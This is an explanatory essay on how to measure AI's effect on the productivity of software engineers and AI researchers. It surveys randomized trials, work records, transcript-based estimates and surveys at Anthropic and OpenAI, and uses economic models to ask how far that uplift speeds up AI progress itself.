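Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how far a gain in one part of a job speeds up the whole. Let *p* be the share of the time that the affected work took before AI, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds it up. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI makes 60 hours of a 100-hour project go four times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to 15 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 55 hours, an overall speedup of about 1.8 times. Even if the 60 hours shrank to zero, the other 40 would remain, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times.

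The share *p* has to be the share of time the work took before AI. In this example, the work that AI speeds up now takes 15 hours out of 55, or 27%. Surveying the team today and using that share in the formula would give a factor of 1.26 instead of 1.8.

The formula also applies to a team only if people move to wherever the work is. Suppose six people write code and four review it, and AI makes the writing four times as fast. If nobody changes jobs, the reviewers can approve only as much as before, so the team's output doesn't rise. It reaches 1.8 times the old level only if about three of the writers become reviewers. A trial that timed the writers would measure a fourfold speedup in both cases.

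Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has since become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, so it gives a whole job's uplift on old tasks. People who can change the mix may gain more. METR's July note starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half the job and the mix had stayed fixed, code output could at most have doubled, so researchers must have changed what they do. Kwa assumes that a researcher's output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times the code with no gain in other work then gives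 √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The result changes little if he assumes that code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work.

The result depends more on how much work each line of code represents. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed both kinds of task wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, which is the middle estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the researcher's factor to about 2.1. Kwa estimates roughly 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

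"Four times the labour" is also ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), distinguishes a company whose staff all work four times as fast from one with four times as many staff. He considers the faster staff much more useful. Extra people may duplicate each other's work, and some research is hard to divide.

### From research labour to AI progress

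AI that speeds up researchers does not give them more computing power, or compute, for their experiments. A simple model captures this:

progress = constant × labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. Doubling both inputs doubles progress. With *a* = 0.5 and the same compute, four times the labour gives 4^0.5 = 2 times the progress. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used one with compute and scientists as the inputs.

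| *a* | Progress with four times the labour | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 2.7 times |

Greenblatt guesses that *a* is 0.55, though he finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Company accounts could narrow this range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that spends well will divide its research spending so that each input's share equals its exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, which hints at a low *a*. But companies do not publish the breakdown needed for this calculation.

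Greenblatt estimates that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. By his estimates, four times the labour speeds up algorithmic research about 2.15 times and AI progress about 1.75 times. By the same steps, eight times the code at Anthropic gives about 2.8 times the research labour, 1.8 times the algorithmic research and 1.5 times the AI progress.

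Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview uses a much more modest conversion. Anthropic's staff put their average productivity uplift at about fourfold, and the company estimated that progress would double only if the uplift were roughly ten times larger. In the simple model, this puts *a* at about 0.19. Greenblatt expects progress to double at around five times the labour, and he is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure if "productivity" means the speed of its staff at everything they do. Anthropic has not published its method. The two views are easier to reconcile if staff were thinking of something like uplift on new tasks, because the true gain in labour would then be well below fourfold.

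### How tightly does compute limit progress?

In the Cobb-Douglas model, enough labour can make progress as fast as you like, however little compute there is. Critics of that assumption think labour and compute are complements, like left and right shoes, so beyond some point extra labour adds almost nothing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, there is a limit to how fast progress can go with a given amount of compute.

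Epoch AI made this case by analogy with US manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital is 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out what such figures would imply for AI research with fixed compute. His formula, which gives the two inputs equal weight, is

progress = [½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labour^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

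where the elasticity is 1 / (1 − *ρ*). Setting present compute and labour to 1 gives these speedups:

| Elasticity | *ρ* | Four times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 2.0 | 32 | no limit |

The choice of elasticity greatly affects forecasts of what fully automated research could do, but matters much less at today's levels of uplift. At four times the labour, varying the elasticity only moves the result between 1.6 and 2.0. The weight on labour, *a*, matters more at this level. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the result from 1.5 to 2.6.

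Davidson doubts that the manufacturing figures apply. They come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. He puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, which implies a ceiling of at least 30 times the present speed. He bases this range mostly on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, which suggest that lower ceilings are implausible.

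Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, the estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. But the largest training runs also grew, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

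The study had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments made up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The study shows what the dispute depends on but doesn't settle it.

Davidson argues that useful experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-full-scale experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet he sees no slowdown in algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. This is evidence against Davidson's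 view, because it suggests that some of the gains may depend on ever larger training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may instead have looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have the compute.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the evidence on compute mixed. It also lists limits that the simple model leaves out, including diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more however fast the researchers are. It cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 means that fully automated research would keep accelerating. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill calculate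 that giving compute a weight of about two-thirds cuts the returns roughly threefold, to below 1, so the weight on compute could determine whether progress speeds up or fades.

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring this directly, as do Cunningham and colleagues. A company could give research teams random amounts of compute, or of both compute and labour, and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, but AI agents could stand in for the extra researchers at lower cost. Alternatively, the company could ask managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

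### What a trial of individuals can observe

Cunningham and colleagues needed to know how much research effort rises with each step in AI capability, but uplift studies have not supplied that figure in a usable form. They estimate that progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research effort by 15%. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's fourfold survey figure is taken at face value and spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, the rise is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

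Comparing two models on the same research work would come closer to this figure than comparing AI with no AI. Such a trial would still measure only people's work, while research effort also includes compute. Someone would have to estimate the remaining steps separately.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Can a trial of individuals observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task time | How much faster does a given list of tasks go? | Yes, but the answer depends on whether the tasks are old or new |
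| Value | How much more is one person's output worth? | Partly, if people choose their own tasks and the trial has a fair way to score the results |
| Team output | How much more does a whole group produce? | No. This takes a trial that assigns AI to whole teams, or a model of how their work fits together |
| Rate of AI progress | How much faster does AI improve? | No. This also takes estimates of the roles of compute and diminishing returns |

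## What do other trials and records of real work show?

METR's early-2025 trial is unusual in finding that AI slowed programmers down. Earlier randomized trials found gains, though they tested simpler tools and mostly had wide confidence intervals. In work records from 2025 and 2026, programmers using AI produced far more code but only modestly more finished software. Hardly any of this evidence comes from machine learning research.

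### Randomized trials from 2022 to 2024

The earliest of these trials also found the largest speedup. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, paid 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as the user typed, and 50 to work without it. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161. The Copilot group therefore took 55.8% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%), a speedup factor of about 2.3 (1.3 to 9).

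Only 35 people in each group finished. The finishers were not randomly selected, so those in one group may have differed from those in the other for reasons unrelated to Copilot. The recorded time ran from when participants opened the exercise until their code first passed 12 automatic tests, so it included breaks. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 after two and a half hours, with no bonus for well-written code.

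Other trials with set tasks found smaller gains. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved Python exercises 42.3% faster with an AI assistant. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues wanted a task closer to real work, so they had 96 Google engineers build a message-logging service inside Google's own code system, starting from ten existing files. Half could use three of Google's AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and made edits on request.

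The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for those without it. Paradis and colleagues prefer an estimate that adjusts for traits they expected to affect speed, such as seniority and how much people normally code. In that estimate, AI reduced the time taken by 21%, a speedup factor of 1.27, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. In a simpler test without the adjustments, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed only about 4% of the time. The trial therefore suggests a speedup but doesn't firmly establish one.

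*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials in which developers did their ordinary work. Microsoft and Accenture gave Copilot to a random selection of developers, while an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to all of its developers in random order over several weeks. Across the 4,867 developers in the three trials, using Copilot raised the number of pull requests per week by 26%.

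Many of the developers who could use Copilot ignored it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks. The plain difference between the groups therefore understates the effect on people who used the tool, and Cui and colleagues scaled it up. If an offer raises average output by 10% and persuades 40% of people to use the tool, the effect on those people is 10% / 0.4 = 25%. (This assumes that the offer does nothing for anyone else.)

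They also made a second estimate by comparing the change in output among those who took up Copilot with the change among those who had not, whatever the reason. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Company | Effect on pull requests, using the random offer | Approximate interval | Effect, using who took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% more | 2% to 53% more | 8% more |
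| Accenture | 18% more | 19% fewer to 55% more | 53% more |
| Manufacturer | 54% more | 30% fewer to 138% more | 2% more |
| All three | 26% more | 6% to 46% more | 6% more |

The second estimate is much lower than the first at Microsoft and much higher at Accenture. Some of the difference is noise, but because it runs in opposite directions at the two companies, no standard correction would turn an observational result into an experimental one.

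Running trials inside companies also proved difficult. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too. Accenture abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. When Cui and colleagues include that trial's incomplete data, the combined gain falls from 26% to 21%.

### Records of work with AI agents

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal for its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

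AI may not have caused all of that rise. To separate its effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the coworkers' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

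Their main estimate by this method is a factor of 1.46 at the levels of use reached in April 2026. The gain was only about 12% when people started and grew as they used the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither clearly rules out zero. He and colleagues think these figures are too low because the methods treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a general change over time instead of an effect of AI. They may be right, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain. Developers also chose when to start, and some may have changed how they worked in other ways in the same month.

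Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the rise, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, although the number of reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. When fewer people look for faults, they find fewer reasons to reverse a change, so the steady reversal rate is only weak evidence that quality did not fall.

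In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to study how much of the extra code ends up in software people can use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

They distinguished autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside a developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the rise to 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. The effect of all three together was much smaller for the outputs closest to users:

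| Output | Multiple of the expected level, with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to the human work that follows coding, such as review. Counting releases may also miss some of the gain, because a release can contain more new features than it used to. But the researchers found little sign of a hidden benefit in four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

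The study covers only public projects, and because it compares people across two years, some of the changes it attributes to AI could have other causes. But Demirer and colleagues found very small effects when they applied the same method to two coding tools without AI. A larger concern is that developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. The matching reduces this problem by requiring the comparison developer to be active on the same date, but activity on one day is a weak predictor of activity in the following months.

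### Estimating hours that nobody measured

METR's transcript analysis of February 2026 used language models to estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it, which counts of code don't measure. The researcher, Amy Deng, collected 5,305 transcripts of colleagues' sessions with Claude Code. One model shortened each transcript but kept the code changes. Another then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero time.

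Deng measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. Someone who typed in nine windows would be counted as spending 90 minutes. If the model estimated that the same work would take six hours without AI, the time savings factor would be 6 / 1.5 = 4. The factors for the seven staff ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

Deng treats these as rough upper bounds on how much AI raised anyone's productivity. She compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. They typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually longer. In the example above, an estimate twice as long as it should be would turn a true factor of 2 into 4. The count of windows can be too high or too low, because one quick message counts as ten minutes of work and half an hour spent reading the output without typing counts as none.

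Even perfect time estimates would overstate the gain, since people give AI the tasks it suits and take on some tasks only because AI makes them quick. One of Deng's colleagues considered eight pull requests and judged that, without AI, they would not have done the equivalent of 3.5 of them, or about 47% of the estimated time. When several staff estimated their own speedups on the same work, every answer was below the method's central figure.

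The transcripts also point to a possible weakness of METR's randomized trials. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. Trials that assign tasks one at a time could miss gains from working on several together, although some of the extra tasks may be worth little.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three language models estimated how many hours each of 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 would have taken an engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up each day's hours for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

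The 2% figure comes from two of only 101 working days, but the share was also 1% in late 2025, so the later rise does not depend on that small starting sample. The exact level is less certain. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also divided the hours among the days on which contributors saved changes, so a week's work saved all at once could look like an impossible amount for one day, even without AI. Epoch calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, not causal evidence.

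### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The table shows the main ones alongside METR's trials.

| Study | Design and participants | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Randomized, one set task, 95 freelancers | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Randomized, ordinary work, 4,867 developers | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–2023 | 26% more pull requests |
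| Paradis and colleagues | Randomized, one set task, 96 Google engineers | Google's coding features, 2024 | 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues | Randomized, own tasks, 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR's repeat | Randomized, own tasks, 57 open-source developers | Newer tools, from August 2025 | 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new) |
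| He and colleagues | Observational, 802 developers at one company | Cursor and Claude Code, 2025–2026 | 1.46 times the pull requests |
| Demirer and colleagues | Observational, over 100,000 GitHub developers | Autocomplete and agents, 2022–2026 | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |
| METR's transcripts | Model's estimates, seven staff | Claude Code, January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks done with it |
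| Epoch AI | Model's estimates, 41 Codex contributors | Not recorded | Days with over 24 hours of estimated manual work rose from 2% to 8% |

If people work the same hours on pull requests of the same size and complete 26% more of them, each one takes 1 / 1.26 as long, or about 21% less time. This happens to match Google's result. This conversion from output to time is only approximate, because pull requests change in size and developers spend time on other things.

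The kind of task probably explains much of the gap between the 56% time saving and METR's 19% slowdown. The freelancers wrote a web server, which is a standard program, and started with an almost empty project. METR's developers worked on mature code and had knowledge of it that the model lacked. A study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single company, where AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

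Studies disagree about whether AI helps experienced or less experienced people more. Less experienced people gained more in the Copilot trials. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse, using a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions among 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6%, with nearly all of the gain going to experienced programmers. Beginners used AI for 37% of their code, against 27% for experienced people, but hardly benefited, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between engineers at different levels.

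One possible explanation is that AI helps beginners on set exercises by supplying knowledge they lack, whereas open-ended work requires someone who can tell when the AI is wrong. None of these studies tested this directly. It would be unsafe to assume that expertise makes frontier researchers gain either less or more from AI.

Newer tools have generally come with larger effects, but the studies can't isolate the contribution of better models. He and colleagues found jumps in output after three model releases, but they found a jump just as large when they tested a made-up release in August 2025. AI use was growing so steadily across the company that almost any date would have shown a jump.

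*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that autonomous agents brought meaningful speed gains only to projects that had not used AI before, while code complexity and warnings rose in all settings.

### What software cannot reveal about research

A limited search of preprints found no randomized trial in which machine learning researchers did their own research with and without AI. The closest was in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), where five of the paper's authors tried to reproduce the results of 20 published papers in machine learning and the social sciences. They made 50 attempts in total, including at least one by hand and one with an AI agent for each paper.

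The five participants had master's degrees in data science and experience with such work. But five is a very small sample, and as authors they knew what the study was testing. Reproducing a paper also starts after someone else has chosen the question, designed the experiment and decided the result was worth publishing. METR's pilot on speeding up a fine-tuning script similarly gave participants a goal and a number to improve.

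*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a way of working in which AI agents search the literature, write code and process data while a person chooses the question and judges the results. The paper lists a controlled test of this approach as future work. Programming studies are informative about the coding involved, because some of it, such as building data pipelines and fixing training code, closely resembles ordinary software work.

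These trials and records show much less about the researcher's part of the work. A programmer usually knows what the program should do and can run tests to check. A researcher has to decide which experiments deserve the available computing power, and the code for a pointless experiment may run perfectly. The researcher also has to interpret the results. If a new training method scores 1% higher, the cause could be the method, a lucky random starting point or a flaw in the test. AI can produce the charts in minutes, but the researcher may still settle on the wrong explanation and need weeks of further experiments to discover the mistake.

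Suppose a team runs ten experiments a month, two of which change what it does next. AI makes experiments easier to set up, so the team runs 30. If the extra 20 test ideas it would once have rejected, perhaps only one of them proves useful. Useful results would then rise by only half while the number of experiments tripled, so counting experiments would overstate AI's benefit. Counting could also understate the benefit. If AI helped the team spot bad ideas early, it might run only five experiments and write less code than before, but learn more.

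## What do AI companies report about their own researchers?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about how their own researchers use AI. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. In August, the company judged that its research was moving significantly faster than it would without AI, but not yet twice as fast. Both estimates could be right, since the first is about people's output and the second is about the pace of progress. But neither comes from comparing similar researchers who worked with and without AI. A search found no comparable figures from Google DeepMind.

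### What Anthropic's staff estimate

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Anthropic's Claude models in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. Anthropic found participants through internal channels and by approaching people directly, so keen users of Claude may have been more likely to answer.

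Anthropic also counted merged pull requests, and the result roughly matched the survey. The number per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. This before-and-after comparison includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. Some of the extra work may also have been worth little. Staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. If that 27% and the 59% of their work that involved Claude are both shares of working time, this extra work was about 16% of everything they did (0.59 × 0.27). It included dashboards and other conveniences, as well as useful but tedious testing and documentation.

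Anthropic acknowledged that developers in METR's early-2025 trial had overestimated their gains, but suggested that its own staff might be better at choosing what to give to AI. The staff said they did not give AI the kinds of work that had slowed METR's developers, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large project. That is plausible, but METR's developers were also free to do any task by hand, and they still slowed down.

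Later estimates were higher. For Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), 16 technical staff estimated that AI raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (twice as productive). Anthropic noted that earlier surveys, which focused on its heaviest users, gave larger gains.

Then, in March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition should exclude tasks that people take on only because AI makes them easy. But Anthropic suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about the definition and expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys report something closer to uplift on new tasks, which would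 raise their estimates.

The estimates rose from 1.5 to 2 to 4 in seven months. The respondents and the models both changed between surveys, so this isn't a growth rate.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked one question about speed and three about value. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce the previous month's value, what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

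The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. Someone who would have needed two months to do a month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced about half the value in a month without it, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably.

The sample is also weak. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. It paid about 70% of the participants, who received $200 on average. METR removed another ten responses that were badly inconsistent or impossible, such as shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%.

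METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they lowered their answers because they knew about the gap between how fast people feel they work and their measured speed. If so, most other people's answers are too high. But METR's staff might also have overcorrected, or AI might suit their work less well.

METR looked closely at the seven people who had answered 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It had doubts about two more because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of AI agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

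Another reason for doubt is that respondents, in retrospect, put their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That is close to the 1.25 times that developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed they had gained, when AI had in fact slowed them down. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, so the comparison proves little, but nothing in the survey suggests that hindsight corrects such overestimates.

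METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. It advises companies to ask about value and to survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be more detached than the people doing the work. It also suggests asking a question with real consequences. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to act on that answer, so METR would like to take AI away from some respondents for a month, with a known probability. Choosing those people at random and comparing their work with everyone else's would make this a small randomized trial.

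### Counting code

Anthropic's counts of merged code do not rely on engineers' opinions of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code, up from a few per cent before Claude Code's release in February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic's system for tracing who wrote each line has gaps.

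Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad the count, but Claude's code may still be wordier. Until late 2025, many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code. By mid-2026, they thought the two were about equal, although not everyone at the company agreed.

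Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reported from Anthropic's October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the filing counts code in the same way as the earlier figure, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. The formula that Thomas Kwa used at METR estimates the increase in output as the square root of the increase in code. It gives about 2.8 times the output for eight times the code, and about 6.7 times the output for 45 times the code. The count alone isn't enough to tell whether researchers' output more than doubled in three months or each line of the extra code was worth much less.

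The time a person would need to do an AI's work can overstate the value of that work. In one case from April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without AI, so the fixes, though clearly useful, were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

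### Tests on research tasks

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

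The 52-fold speedup measures how much faster the code ran after Claude's changes, but the person who requested them might have saved an afternoon or nothing at all. The figure also depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The comparison with earlier models and with a person on the same task is more informative. It is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work, in which someone has already set the goal and can measure success automatically.

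Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to research judgement. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher set off in a direction that turned out to be a detour, all from real work sessions between January and March 2026. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

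Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, so Mythos Preview's 64% win rate doesn't mean that it has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models are improving, unless the judge simply favours answers from newer Claude models.

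In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It doesn't convert into a speedup, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and some of the work it leads might not be worth a person's time.

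### OpenAI's agent hours

OpenAI has reported that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

This figure measures only how long agents run, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so it does not mean that each person has the equivalent of three extra researchers. An agent running day and night logs three workdays every 24 hours, even if it only repeats a failed experiment. But an agent may also finish in an hour what would take a person all day. The figure could therefore be far above or far below the amount of human work the agents replace.

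OpenAI's spending figures have the same weakness, because they measure how much AI people use rather than how much they gain from it. Its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. These figures count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain its computing systems. Spending this high suggests that the AI is useful, but not how useful. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too, which alone could have led to more experiments.

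OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed is a better measure of the quality of their work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. The analysis leaves out sessions whose outcome was unclear, so the true success rate could be higher or lower. Agents did very little high-level planning.

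OpenAI also found that researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal channels. Attendance fell at the regular sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. When an agent answers a question that a colleague would have answered, the colleague also saves time, which a study that timed only the person asking would not measure.

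In the same post, OpenAI judged that it had reached its own goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* relied on the 16 staff members to estimate their own productivity and, more importantly, to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of even an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded mainly from this claim that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Its own tests could no longer establish the claim, because Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of one set of research tasks and scored 0.613 on another, just above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic had set for ruling out entry-level ability.

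So the case depended largely on the survey. Anthropic asked whether better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of the participants thought they could.

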